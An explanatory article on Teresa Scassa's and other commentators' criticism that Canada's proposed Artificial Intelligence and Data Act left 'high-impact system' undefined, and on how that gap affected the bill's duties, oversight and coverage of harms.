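# Teresa Scassa on the undefined "high-impact system" in Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

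## The bill, its missing definition and what depended on it

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA, was a proposed Canadian law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. The federal government introduced it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, and it died in Parliament in January 2025. Most of its duties applied only to "high-impact systems", but the bill left the criteria for identifying those systems to regulations, which the federal cabinet would have written after Parliament passed the bill.

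Teresa Scassa, who holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy at the University of Ottawa, made this gap a central part of a wider critique. The fullest version is *Regulating AI in Canada* (Scassa, 2023), a *Canadian Bar Review* article that ends by recommending that Canada scrap AIDA and start again with a proper consultation. Scassa also testified before the House of Commons committee that studied the bill and spoke about it at conferences. Scassa's slides for a law librarians' meeting in May 2023 set out which organisations AIDA would cover (Scassa, 2023).

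### A definition with nothing in it

Clause 5(1) of AIDA defined a high-impact system as any AI system that meets the high-impact criteria "established in regulations". (Provisions of a Canadian bill are "clauses" and become "sections" once the bill is law, so commentators use both words for the same provision.) In *Comparison of key provisions in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, the lawyers Hearn and Young (2022) compare this definition with the matching part of the European Union's draft AI Act. The Canadian column of their table contains only the one-sentence definition, while the European column goes on to list eight fields, including employment, education and law enforcement, in which the draft treated specified kinds of system as high-risk.

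Clause 5(1) defined a "high-impact system" by reference to criteria set in regulations, and clause 36(b) let the Governor in Council make regulations "establishing criteria for the purpose of the definition" in clause 5(1). Neither clause contained any criteria or mentioned how many people a system affects, how badly it could hurt them, or what it is used for. Clause 36(b) also gave the cabinet no list of factors to weigh in choosing the criteria.

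Elizabeth May, a Green Party member of Parliament, raised this in the House on 7 March 2023. She complained of "a great deal of tautology" in the AI part of the bill, read out the definition, and pointed out that the regulations did not exist yet. "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

"Tautology" is slightly too strong, because the definition would have worked like any other once the cabinet had written criteria. The bill left the definition incomplete but provided a way to complete it. Still, the question about timing was fair. When the House voted to approve the bill in principle seven weeks later, members still could not have named a single system that was certain to be high-impact. In *New laws to strengthen Canadians’ privacy protection and trust in the digital* (2022), the government had announced the bill as a source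 of "clear rules" on responsible AI development.

### Who writes a statute, and who writes regulations

The missing definition matters because of who would have written it. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), the Library of Parliament's guide to the bill, explains how a bill becomes a statute. The House of Commons and the Senate must both pass it, and it must then receive Royal Assent, the Crown's formal approval, before coming into force. Along the way, members can debate and change the wording.

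Regulations bind people just as a statute does, but they need no new vote of Parliament. A 2012 Government of Canada directive describes them as law made by a body or person Parliament has empowered, such as the cabinet, a minister or an agency. The statute must grant that power expressly, and clause 36(b) was such a grant. The "Governor in Council" it names is the Governor General acting on the cabinet's advice, which in practice means the cabinet.

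AIDA divided the power to make regulations between the cabinet and the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, who would have overseen the law and whose department also promotes the Canadian AI industry. Under clause 37, the Minister could make rules about paperwork, namely what records to keep, when to publish a description of a system and how to give notice of harm. Clause 36 left the rest to the cabinet, including which systems counted as high-impact. The Minister could not delegate the power to make regulations, but could delegate nearly every other power to a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, a senior official in the same department.

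A government cannot finalize regulations until the statute that authorizes them receives Royal Assent, but it can publish a draft before then. A Government of Canada paper on an earlier bill, the proposed Impact Assessment Act, provides a close parallel. That bill moved authority over the "Project List", which determines what kinds of project require federal assessment, from the environment minister to the cabinet. The government published a proposed list while the bill was still pending. By contrast, members debating AIDA in March 2023 had no draft criteria, and Scassa's article of that year describes the regulations as still undrafted.

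Clause 41 softens the problem a little, because it would also have let the cabinet choose the date or dates on which AIDA's provisions came into force. The cabinet could have delayed the duties on high-impact systems until the criteria were ready, though clause 41 did not require it to. Such a delay would have spared companies a period in which the law was in force but nobody knew whom it bound.

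### What hung on the term

AIDA defined an "artificial intelligence system" broadly, as any technology that works at least partly on its own, processes data about human activities by machine learning "or another technique", and produces content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. Much ordinary software fits that description, so the bill needed a narrower category for the heavier duties. In testimony to the House committee (openparliament.ca), Carole Piovesan called the high-impact label "a trigger to determine when governance is required" and gave GPS as an example of an everyday system that should fall outside the category.

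Charland and colleagues went through the 2022 text provision by provision, and Hearn and Young reproduced the wording of clauses 6 to 12. Between them they give this picture of which parts needed the trigger:

| Clause | Duty, power or offence | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Set measures for anonymizing data and for managing anonymized data | Any AI system |
| 7 | Assess whether a system is high-impact | Any AI system |
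| 8 | Identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | High-impact systems |
| 9 | Monitor whether the mitigation measures are followed and whether they work | High-impact systems |
| 10 | Keep records of those measures and of the reasons for the clause 7 assessment | Any AI system, as far as the other clauses reach it |
| 11 | Publish a plain-language description of the system | High-impact systems |
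| 12 | Notify the Minister of actual or likely material harm | High-impact systems |
| 17 | Minister may order people to stop using or supplying a system | High-impact systems |
| 28 | Minister may publish information about a dangerous system | Any AI system |
| 39 | Offence of knowingly or recklessly making a seriously harmful system available | Any AI system |

The bill defined "biased output" as output that disadvantages an individual, without justification, on a ground of discrimination that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

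If an Ontario firm sold employers in other provinces software that ranks job applicants, AIDA would have applied to it, because the bill covered interprovincial and international trade. Clause 7 would have required the firm to assess whether its software was high-impact, using a method and criteria that the cabinet was to set by regulation.

If the software is a high-impact system, the firm has to look for ways the ranking could harm applicants or discriminate against them, and take measures to reduce those risks. It has to check that people follow the measures and that the measures work. It has to explain on a public website what the software is for, what kind of output it produces and what the firm has done about the risks. Whoever manages the software's operation has to publish a similar description of how it is actually used. If the software causes material harm, or seems likely to, the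 firm has to tell the Minister as soon as feasible.

If the system is not high-impact, almost none of these requirements apply. The firm still has to record its reasons and follow the rules on anonymized data if it handles any.

Much therefore depended on whether a system was high-impact, and the firm itself was the first to decide. Under clause 13, the Minister could order the firm to provide its records, including its reasons for deciding that a system was not high-impact. Under clause 15, the Minister could order an audit at the firm's expense, but only with reasonable grounds to believe that the firm had contravened one of clauses 6 to 12. An auditor would still have needed the criteria for a high-impact system to say whether the firm's decision was wrong.

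Clause 30 made it an offence to violate any of clauses 6 to 12. A company convicted on indictment, the more serious form of prosecution, faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3 percent of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. A company could be guilty of violating clauses 8, 9, 11 or 12 only if its system was high-impact.

The missing definition could have mattered most to people outside the industry because of clause 17. This clause let the Minister order an immediate halt to a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it created "a serious risk of imminent harm". Clause 28 used the same standard of danger and applied to other systems too, but it only let the Minister publish information, and not confidential business information. If the cabinet's criteria had failed to anticipate a dangerous system, the Minister could have warned the public about it under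 AIDA but could not have used clause 17 to stop it.

### What did not depend on it

Scassa sorts AIDA's obligations into three groups, covering anonymized data, AI systems generally and high-impact systems, and treats the last group as the bill's core focus. The other two groups were limited. The duties for AI systems generally amounted to little more than the clause 7 assessment and its accompanying records.

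Clause 6, the duty on anonymized data, applied to anyone who processed such data or made it available while designing, developing or using an AI system for interprovincial or international trade, whether or not the system was high-impact. But they had to set their measures "in accordance with the regulations", so clause 6 also depended on regulations the cabinet had yet to make, though not the ones that would define "high-impact system".

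Clause 39 was far more complete as it stood. It prohibited making an AI system available for use, without lawful excuse, while knowing that its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm to someone or substantial damage to someone's property, or being reckless about that likelihood. The offence applied only if the system's use then caused such harm or damage. The clause also covered making a system available in order to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual. Clause 38 made it an offence to possess personal information for use in an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from a crime.

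These offences carried AIDA's heaviest penalties. A company could have faced a fine of up to $25 million or 5 percent of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, and an individual up to five years less a day in prison. None of the offences depended on the cabinet's criteria. A court would have had to decide what counts as "serious" harm, which the bill also left undefined, but courts routinely make that kind of judgement.

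Clause 39 was a poor substitute for the missing duties, though. It applied only after somebody had been hurt, and only to a supplier who had known of the danger or been reckless about it. It would probably not have covered a firm that had merely failed to test its hiring software. Clauses 8 and 9 were meant to make such a firm look for the problem beforehand, but they could not operate without the definition. If AIDA had come into force without it, the act would have amounted to a few criminal offences for the worst conduct and, if the cabinet had written those regulations, some rules on anonymized data.

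### From tabling to prorogation

The government tabled Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. Two of its three acts reworked a privacy bill that had died the year before. AIDA was new, and Scassa notes that no public discussion or consultation had preceded it; the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2022) likewise said it surprised the public. The House approved the bill at second reading on 24 April 2023 and sent it to committee. The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) lists 34 committee meetings on it, from 26 September 2023 to 26 September 2024. In November 2023, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee amendments that would have replaced the missing definition with a schedule of uses. Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, before the committee had finished its work. This ended the session and, as *Missed opportunities in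 AI regulation* records, every bill still before Parliament, so the cabinet never acquired the power to write the criteria.

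## Leaving the definition to regulations: legal certainty and the claim of agility

Scassa calls AIDA "almost a regulatory blank cheque" and bases the case against it on several gaps, including the missing definition of "high-impact system". The *Canadian Bar Review* article starts with that definition, on which the bill's main duties depended. It adds that the cabinet and the Minister would also have had to decide most of what those duties required and much of what happened to a firm that ignored them. Members of Parliament therefore could not tell from the text whom the bill would bind or what it would require.

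To support the claim that so much else was missing, Scassa goes through the bill clause by clause. These are the main items:

| What the bill left open | Who would have decided |
|---|---|
| Which systems are high-impact | Cabinet |
| How a firm must assess whether its own system is high-impact | Cabinet |
| What a firm must do to mitigate and monitor risks | Cabinet |
| How to anonymize data | Cabinet |
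| When harm is "material", so that a firm must report it | Cabinet |
| What qualifies a person to audit a system | Cabinet |
| Which further government bodies AIDA does not cover | Cabinet |
| Which breaches lead to administrative penalties, and how large the penalties are | Cabinet |
| What records to keep, and when and how to publish descriptions or give notice | Minister |

Administrative penalties are fines that officials impose without a criminal trial. Under clause 29, the cabinet would have decided which breaches attract them, which of those are "minor", "serious" or "very serious", whether each day of a breach counts separately, and how a firm can appeal. The clause itself specified little beyond the purpose of the penalties, which was to promote compliance and "not to punish". The bill set maximum fines for criminal offences, so a firm could see the worst case, but not what penalty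 to expect for an ordinary breach.

The "almost" in Scassa's phrase is a small qualification. The bill contained some complete offences and defined "harm" and "biased output", so the cabinet did not have complete discretion, but the definitions excluded very little. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, pointed out in *AIDA's regulation of AI in Canada* (2023) that "harm" had no minimum threshold. On his reading, AIDA could have reached a robot vacuum cleaner that might knock over a flower pot. Sookman contrasts this with the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, in which Parliament defined a "danger to human health or safety" and so gave the people writing regulations something to work from.

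Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau use the same image in *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, where they object to both the limited democratic oversight and the lack of legal certainty. Once the cabinet publishes its criteria, a firm's uncertainty about its own position ends or mostly ends, but Parliament still has no say over those criteria because it does not vote on them.

### What "agile" means

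The bill's preamble defended leaving so much to regulations by calling "an agile regulatory framework" necessary to help organizations comply with the rules and to promote innovation. On this reasoning, if technology changes quickly, the rules should be in regulations, which a government can change quickly.

Scassa answers that this misunderstands agility. The word comes from software development, where a 2001 manifesto put responding to change ahead of following a plan. It later spread to business management and then to policy. Scassa relies on a 2020 World Economic Forum report that describes agile regulation as a cycle of learning, in which a regulator watches how a technology develops, tries an approach, measures the results and adjusts. The regulator uses guidance, standards and codes of practice, which are easier to revise than binding law. It may also run a regulatory sandbox, which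 lets firms try out new products under its supervision. Canadian securities regulators and the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner have sandboxes, and Norway's data protection authority set one up for AI.

Agility does not depend on keeping a statute thin. The World Economic Forum itself wrote that a more rigid framework "need not necessarily be a barrier to agility". Agility does require a body to monitor and measure, and Scassa finds none in AIDA. Moving the norms from a statute to regulations changes who writes them but does not create a feedback loop.

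The bill would have put the Minister in charge of policing the AI industry, helped by a new Commissioner who, Scassa objects, would have had no independence and no security of tenure. Six months before the bill, the Prime Minister's mandate letter of December 2021 had told the same Minister to support AI innovation and research in Canada. The bill allowed for an advisory committee, but the Minister would have chosen whether to publish its advice.

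Agility is a weaker argument for an independent regulator than conflict of interest. Scassa mentions that Health Canada, a government department that answers to a minister, was setting up a sandbox for advanced therapies, so a regulator evidently does not have to be independent to experiment. The industry department could have done the same if it had hired the right people. The case for independence rests on the simpler point that a minister whose job is to grow an industry has a reason to regulate it leniently.

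### Would the regulations have arrived?

Scassa also warns that key parts of the law might never take effect. In a 2022 blog post that Sookman quotes, Scassa wonders whether the missing pieces would be in place "within this decade". Scassa's evidence is the private right of action in Canada's Anti-Spam Law, which would let people sue for compensation when somebody breaks that law. Parliament passed it in 2010. According to Scassa, it cannot take effect until the government drafts the necessary regulations, which it still had not done twelve years later.

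The official record differs from this account. In December 2013 the cabinet set 1 July 2017 as the start date for the private right of action. On 2 June 2017 it cancelled that date in an *Order in Council Repealing the Coming into Force of the Private Right* (2017), published in the Canada Gazette. The explanatory note describes letters from business groups, including the Retail Council of Canada and the Canadian Marketing Association, who argued that the law was too ambiguous to expose firms to lawsuits and that Parliament should review it first. The note doesn't mention missing regulations, and a cabinet still waiting for regulations is unlikely to have set a start date. In a note on the order, *CASL Private Right of Action Delayed* (2017), the law firm Torys pointed out that the provisions remained in the statute.

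So the example does not support Scassa's point, and the article gives no other. It does show a related danger, because a cabinet can keep part of an enacted law out of force for years without going back to Parliament, and clause 41 of AIDA would have given it the same control over start dates. The reason for the 2017 delay is also awkward for AIDA's defenders, because businesses won it by complaining that the law was unclear, and those facing AIDA would have had at least as good a complaint.

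Still, this is a warning about what might happen, and Canadian governments do write the regulations that statutes call for, at least some of the time. The rest of the anti-spam law came into force in stages in 2014 and 2015, and Sookman counts more than 35 regulations in force under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

### A hiring tool in 2022

Suppose that in late 2022 the Ontario firm whose software ranks job applicants asks a lawyer whether AIDA would cover its product.

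The lawyer can confirm that the bill would apply to the firm. But most of the firm's duties depend on whether the software is high-impact, and neither the criteria nor the method for assessing this exists yet, so the best advice the lawyer can give is to wait.

Suppose the firm also sells in Europe. The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, listed high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment, as Scassa noted in the 2023 slides. The lawyer could have found that in a few minutes, though the draft might still have changed.

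This contrast has limits, because AIDA was a bill and nobody owed any duties under it in 2022. But the firm could not plan. Rules like AIDA's are meant to influence how people design a system before it hurts anyone, and a firm choosing its training data in 2022 might still be selling the product when the law took effect. The firm also had no sensible way to tell Parliament whether the bill was too strict or too lax for companies like itself.

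As of December 2026, the main duties on high-risk recruitment systems do not yet apply to the European firm either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment among the uses that the delay covers. If the new date holds, the hiring firm will first have to comply more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

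The EU says it delayed because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their national authorities. Europe had put the list of uses in the statute but left much of the detail on how to comply until later, and that detail did not arrive on time. This supports Scassa's worry about deferred rules better than the anti-spam law does. It also shows the limits of a statutory definition, because the European firm knows that the law covers it but has waited years to find out exactly how to comply.

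### The government's reply

In March 2023 the government responded to its critics with *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, usually known as the Companion Document. The government argued there that putting the criteria in regulations could let it identify the relevant systems precisely, fit with foreign rules such as the EU's, and update the criteria as the technology advanced.

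It also set out a timetable of six months of consultation after Royal Assent, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft and three months before the first regulations took effect. That adds up to two years, so AIDA would have started no sooner than 2025. The government promised to develop and evaluate its regulations with stakeholders "on a regular cycle", which sounds much like the feedback loop that Scassa had found missing, but nothing in the bill required such a cycle.

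The argument about speed has some merit. Bill C-27 spent more than thirty months before Parliament and never passed, so a two-year regulatory process looks quick by comparison. But two years is still slow compared with the technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the tabling of the bill and the publication of the Companion Document.

The most useful part of the paper for the hiring firm was a list of seven factors that the government would consider in deciding what counts as high-impact. Here they are, with a rough attempt to apply them to the ranking software:

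| Factor | The ranking software |
|---|---|
| Evidence of risks to health, safety or human rights | Yes, because it could discriminate |
| Severity of the potential harm | A lost job, which can be serious |
| Scale of use | Depends on sales |
| Harm that has already happened | The government itself cites a résumé screener that discriminated against women |
| Whether people can reasonably opt out | Hard for someone who wants the job |
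| Economic or social imbalances, or the age of those affected | The employer usually has more power than the applicant |
| How well another law already regulates the risk | Human rights law already prohibits discrimination in hiring |

Most of the seven factors point towards coverage, but the last points away from it. The government did not say how to weigh them or how much of any one was enough, and it described them as only "among" the key factors. But it separately listed systems that screen people for jobs among those "of interest" to it. By the spring of 2023, the firm's lawyer could have given a much more useful answer, "probably yes" instead of "wait".

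The Companion Document had no force of law, though. A later cabinet could have dropped a factor or left hiring out altogether, and a job applicant could not have gone to court to enforce the document. In *Planned Obsolescence*, a report for CIPPIC, the University of Ottawa's public interest technology law clinic, Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023) also object that a small business would have had to check the act, the regulations and the government's explanation to learn whether the law covered it. They dispute the government's point about foreign rules as well, arguing that a definition in the act would make it easier to align with the EU's.

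The government defended the Minister's two jobs by saying that ministerial control would let policy and enforcement "move together as the technology evolves". This is a decent argument for coordination, but it does not address the conflict of interest.

### The same objection from a pro-innovation lawyer

In a second post, written after the Companion Document came out, Sookman dismisses the factors as "vague high level criteria" and compares AIDA to an imaginary tax law. The government would ask Parliament to replace the Income Tax Act with a shell, leaving who pays tax, on what income and with what deductions to later regulations. It would publish an "Income Tax Companion Document" to reassure everyone. Sookman says nobody would accept this for tax, yet the government wanted it for AI.

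The comparison with income tax captures what troubles Sookman most, the loss of Parliament's role, though it is a little unfair because income tax is a mature field and AI regulation was new. Rules on AI can involve hard choices about free expression, copyright and discrimination, and Sookman thinks elected members should make those choices in public. The first post warned that the public might get only about 60 days to comment on draft regulations, but the government's timetable turned out to allow nine months of consultation in total. Even so, people who respond to a consultation can't rewrite the draft themselves, as a House committee can with a bill.

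Sookman accepts that Canada's Supreme Court lets Parliament delegate broadly, and does not claim that this delegation was unconstitutional. In the posts, Sookman relies on Justice Côté's dissent in the court's carbon-pricing case and on the American rule that a legislature must give those it delegates to an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Neither was binding in Canada, so this is an argument about good lawmaking. Sookman wrongly describes the power to choose the regulated systems as the Minister's, when clause 36 gave it to the cabinet. This may have made little practical difference, since the cabinet would probably have acted on the Minister's advice.

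Sookman also criticises the empty definition, though he shares little of Scassa's outlook. He favours the United Kingdom's "pro-innovation" approach, which relies on existing regulators, and asks whether it was too early for Canada to pass an AI law at all. Scassa wants regulation that covers more kinds of harm than AIDA did. Both had reason to fear the empty definition, because a cabinet could have made it cover almost everything or almost nothing. As part of the solution, both would give existing bodies such as the Canadian Human Rights Commission a bigger role.

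### Proposed repairs

Liauw and Krishnamurthy wanted the act itself to define high-impact systems, as those with "a high or substantial impact on the rights of Canadians". On its own this would not have helped the hiring firm much, because "substantial" is nearly as open to interpretation as "high-impact". Their other suggestion was more useful, because it would have had Parliament move the considerations in the Companion Document into the act, where they would bind the cabinet and a court could apply them.

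After a roundtable with more than 30 participants in October 2023, The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, and McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote their *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023). It recommends that the act set out the factors for deciding which systems it covers, name a minimum list of high-impact systems, and let the government add others by regulation. By then the Minister had outlined a list of uses, and some participants feared that too specific a list would miss important classes, such as AI in financial services.

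This looks like the best of the proposals on the definition. If hiring were on the minimum list, the firm would have its answer on the day the bill passed, and members of Parliament would have voted on its inclusion. The cabinet could still respond to new technology by adding to the list. The draft EU act worked similarly, and Sookman notes that it contained criteria for what could be added. The government therefore didn't need an empty definition to have flexibility.

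Scassa, who wanted to scrap the bill, suggested more money and powers for existing regulators, and perhaps an independent agency to oversee a future law. The other two proposals kept AIDA but called for independent oversight. Liauw and Krishnamurthy cited guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, that regulators should operate at arm's length from government. The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy preferred a commissioner appointed by Parliament. Without independent oversight, even a perfect list would have left the hiring firm answering to the minister responsible for promoting its industry.

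## Which systems and which harms the law would have reached

Because AIDA left "high-impact system" undefined, the firm selling the hiring software could not be sure of its duties. Nor could anyone tell how much harm to the applicants ranked by the software the law would not have covered.

### Harm below the line

Scassa describes AIDA as risk regulation, which puts duties on riskier activities and leaves the rest mostly free of them. AIDA relies largely on ex ante tools, such as testing and impact assessment, which apply before anyone is harmed, rather than ex post tools, such as lawsuits and complaints. Scassa thinks the ex ante approach suits AI, for reasons she takes from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski. Victims of a faulty system may struggle to prove what caused their loss or to put a figure on it. Rules that influence a system's design can protect everyone it affects without each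 person having to sue.

Kaminski also warns that calling discrimination a "risk" treats it as something to expect and manage, and that a regulator who weighs it against benefits to society may dismiss even "immense individual harms". Scassa applies this to AIDA, arguing that by regulating this way, Canada would have accepted some harm and bias for the sake of innovation, "up to the point of the as yet undefined 'high impact'".

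Members of Parliament couldn't tell from AIDA's text which systems it would cover. Any law of this kind needs a threshold, since few people want the government auditing film recommendations, but the cabinet could have set AIDA's almost anywhere. If it had decided that only systems used on more than a million people were high-impact, the Ontario firm, with a few dozen employers as clients, might have fallen below the threshold. AIDA would then not have required the firm to check whether its software marked down women. The bill equally allowed a threshold of a thousand people, so members who voted for it would have been accepting an unknown amount of harm.

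Discrimination by a low-impact system would still have been illegal under human rights law, and clause 39 covered the worst conduct whether or not a system was high-impact. Parliament would have accepted only that nobody had to look for the problem in advance. AIDA did not rule out harm from high-impact systems either. The EU's 2021 draft banned some uses of AI outright, but AIDA banned no technology. A firm could have kept selling a high-impact system with some risk remaining if it took the required measures and the Minister did not order it to stop.

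### "High impact" and "high risk"

Scassa notes, without developing the point much, that the EU uses the label "high risk" rather than "high-impact". Risk usually combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, while impact refers to the effect itself. A thoroughly tested hiring tool may be unlikely to discriminate but still have a large effect on who gets work. Read literally, "high-impact" could therefore have covered important systems that work well.

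The difference between "high-impact" and the EU draft's "high-risk" was probably small in practice. The EU draft listed uses such as recruitment, so a firm could not escape the label just by showing that its own product was safe. The first factor in the Companion Document was evidence of "risks of harm", so the Government of Canada also had risk in mind when it explained "impact". A hiring firm could therefore learn very little from the choice of word about whether the law would cover its system.

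### Sectors that already have a regulator

AI is used across many sectors, so a general law on AI overlaps with the work of existing regulators. Transport Canada already deals with automated vehicles, the Competition Bureau with algorithms that might help firms restrict competition, and the Privacy Commissioner with personal data. Scassa thinks a wish to avoid interfering with these regulators shaped AIDA, but says its reach is hard to assess because "high-impact system" is undefined. Scassa suggests that the eventual definition, "and any exclusions added to the definition", might resolve the overlaps.

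The definition of "high-impact" could have excluded a system because it was fairly harmless, or because it was dangerous but another body was already dealing with it. The Minister's 2023 list excluded medical devices for the second reason, since Health Canada regulates them.

Excluding a field because another law covers it is sensible if the other regulator has the powers and staff to handle AI. In the 2023 slides, Scassa points out that AIDA did nothing to increase the powers or resources of existing regulators. The cabinet could have excluded a whole field because of a law that might predate machine learning.

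Clause 26 dealt with overlap between regulators only by letting the Minister share information with other regulators if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a firm had broken, or was likely to break, a law they enforced. In 2023, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry proposed loosening this test and letting several regulators send information back. Sharing more information would have helped, but it would not by itself have settled which regulator was responsible for what.

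Discrimination is the clearest case of overlap, because AIDA took its list of prohibited grounds from the Canadian Human Rights Act. Suppose a bank uses the Ontario firm's software, and the software ranks women lower. Banks come under that Act, so a rejected applicant could complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission and perhaps receive compensation. AIDA would have required the firm to look for the bias beforehand, but only if the software met what Scassa calls the "elusive definition" of high impact.

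The two laws would therefore have had different roles. If the software did not count as high-impact, the applicant could only have filed a complaint, and she would first have had to find out that something was wrong. The government conceded in the Companion Document that people "may never be aware" of bias by an AI system.

Under AIDA, the industry department would have had the difficult task of deciding what counted as discrimination. The Act's definition of biased output excluded differences in treatment that had a "justification". The government gave the example of a lender, which has good reason to consider income even though income often correlates with race and gender. But the government would not have considered the result justified if a system amplified that correlation or used stand-ins for race as signs of creditworthiness.

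Scassa suggests giving the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which has long dealt with discrimination, a more proactive role in regulating biased AI. This makes sense for a bank, but the Canadian Human Rights Act does not cover most private employers. A shop in Alberta, for example, comes under Alberta's human rights law. If a firm supplied the same biased software to both, AIDA could have made it fix the software once for both customers, which is an advantage of regulating the supplier.

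### Harm to one person and harm to a group

AIDA defined "harm" as physical or psychological injury, property damage or financial loss suffered by an individual. Its definition of "biased output" likewise concerned unfavourable treatment of "an individual". Scassa objects that both definitions leave out groups and communities, which she sees as an ideological choice.

The federal government had already used a broader list for itself. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal policy on automated systems that help make government decisions. This is how the effects it counted in 2023 compare with AIDA's definition of harm:

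| Area | "Harm" in AIDA | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Physical or psychological harm to an individual | Health or well-being of individuals or communities |
| Money and property | Economic loss to an individual, or damage to an individual's property | Economic interests of individuals, entities or communities |
| Rights | Not listed; AIDA dealt with discrimination separately, as biased output | Rights of individuals or communities |
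| Equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Not listed | Effects on individuals |
| Environment | Not listed | Ongoing sustainability of an ecosystem |

It is hard to see why effects on a community should count when a department uses software but not when a company does.

Scassa gives the example of a system with racially biased results. One person loses a job, which AIDA would have counted as an economic loss. The group continues to suffer poverty, alienation and disenfranchisement, harms that Scassa considers just as important and much harder to measure. She adds that some biases may be easier to see in a group than in any one case.

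For example, suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants with similar qualifications go through the hiring software, and it recommends 200 of the white applicants and 120 of the Black applicants. If the bias only took recommendations away from Black applicants, 80 of them lost out because of it. The software rejected 880 Black applicants, so each had a one in eleven chance of being among those 80. None of them could show from these figures alone that the bias probably made the difference, even though it did for 80 of them. Human rights tribunals apply an easier test, whether race was a factor, but an applicant who sees only her own rejection still has little evidence of that.

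Scassa's related complaint that AIDA concentrated on easily quantified harms is less convincing, because the Act's list of harms included psychological harm, which is hard to quantify.

The journalist Erica Ifill went further than Scassa. She told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence*, 2023) that the definition of harm was so "individualized" that the bill was "effectively toothless". That is too strong, because the bill also required firms to deal with biased output, and that requirement did not depend on the definition of harm.

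### Would better criteria have fixed this?

AIDA limited "harm" to individuals, but it did not set criteria for high-impact systems, and nothing in it stopped the cabinet from counting effects on communities. Scassa is therefore not quite accurate when she writes that the bill defined "high-risk AI systems in terms of their impacts on individuals" and so appears to exclude groups. The factors in the Companion Document already included social and economic imbalances. Under the Minister's 2023 amendments, the cabinet would have had to consider effects on "the economy or any other aspect of Canadian society" whenever it changed the list of high-impact uses.

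The cabinet could therefore have classed a system as high-impact because of its effect on a community, but the resulting duties would still have been narrow. Clause 8 required measures against "harm or biased output", clause 9 required monitoring of those measures, and clauses 12 and 17 also depended on harm. If a system that ranks social media posts had qualified because of its effect on elections, its operator would have had to look for injuries to individual users and discrimination against them, but would have had no duty to address the effect on elections.

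The 2023 amendments would not have solved this. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, a markup of the whole act by the lawyers Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), shows both definitions unchanged. A new clause 10 would have required a firm to assess a high-impact system's "adverse impacts", a phrase that could include damage to a community. But the clause would have required measures only against harm or biased output, so a firm could have recorded damage to a community without having to reduce it. Scassa is right that AIDA neglected groups, but the fault was in the definition of harm, and defining "high-impact system" would not have fixed it.

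This probably matters less than it seems for the hiring software. On collective harm, the government replied that AIDA would make businesses assess and reduce bias in advance. To find the bias, the firm would have to compare Black and white applicants as groups. If it then removed the bias, about 80 people would regain their recommendations, and their community would benefit too.

The definition covers collective harms less well when they are more than the sum of individual injuries. Kim and Thomasen (2023) give environmental damage, the loss of collective privacy and violations of Indigenous peoples' sovereignty over their data as examples in *Submission to The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on Bill C-27*, written for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), a charity that works for gender equality in Canadian law. They wanted "harm" to include harm to an "identifiable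 group" and damage to collectively owned or public property. The text would have been simple to change, but firms would still have needed guidance on which groups to consider and how to measure the harm.

One of their examples does little to support their case. In 2023 an American eating disorder charity replaced its helpline staff, who had recently voted to unionize, with a chatbot. An activist who tried it said that everything it suggested had contributed to the activist's own eating disorder. AIDA's definition of harm already covered economic loss to an individual, such as a worker's lost wages, and physical or psychological harm to an individual, such as illness caused by bad advice. The example works better as a warning about the high-impact threshold, because a cabinet writing criteria in 2022 might easily have overlooked helplines.

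### Bias that AIDA would have missed

Kim and Thomasen also thought the definition of biased output was too narrow, and worried that it would miss discrimination by proxy, where a system doesn't use sex or race directly but uses something correlated with it. For example, Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned to prefer men, partly by giving lower scores to graduates of women's colleges. The worry seems misplaced, because the definition covered treating someone worse "directly or indirectly", and the government said that this included proxies.

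Their other objection is stronger. Poverty is not a prohibited ground under the Canadian Human Rights Act, so software that scored people lower for living in a poor neighbourhood would not have produced "biased output" as the bill defined it, unless the neighbourhood also correlated with a prohibited ground such as race.

Adrian Schauer, who runs a home care software company, told the committee that a model might conclude that left-handed people can manage with less home care. Left-handedness is not a prohibited ground of discrimination, so this would not have counted as "biased output" under AIDA. But if the patients got sicker as a result, that would be physical harm to individuals, and AIDA would have required measures against the risk if the system was high-impact. The definition of "harm" could therefore cover some cases that the definition of "biased output" left out.

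### Government and the security agencies

AIDA would not have covered some systems, however the cabinet defined "high-impact". The bill excluded federal government institutions and anything under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. The cabinet could have extended these exclusions to other departments and agencies.

Scassa objects that the defence exclusion covered ordinary office uses as well as military ones. In 2020, news outlets reported that the Department of National Defence had contracted for an AI application to help with hiring, much like the Ontario firm's. The EU's 2021 draft exempted only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes.

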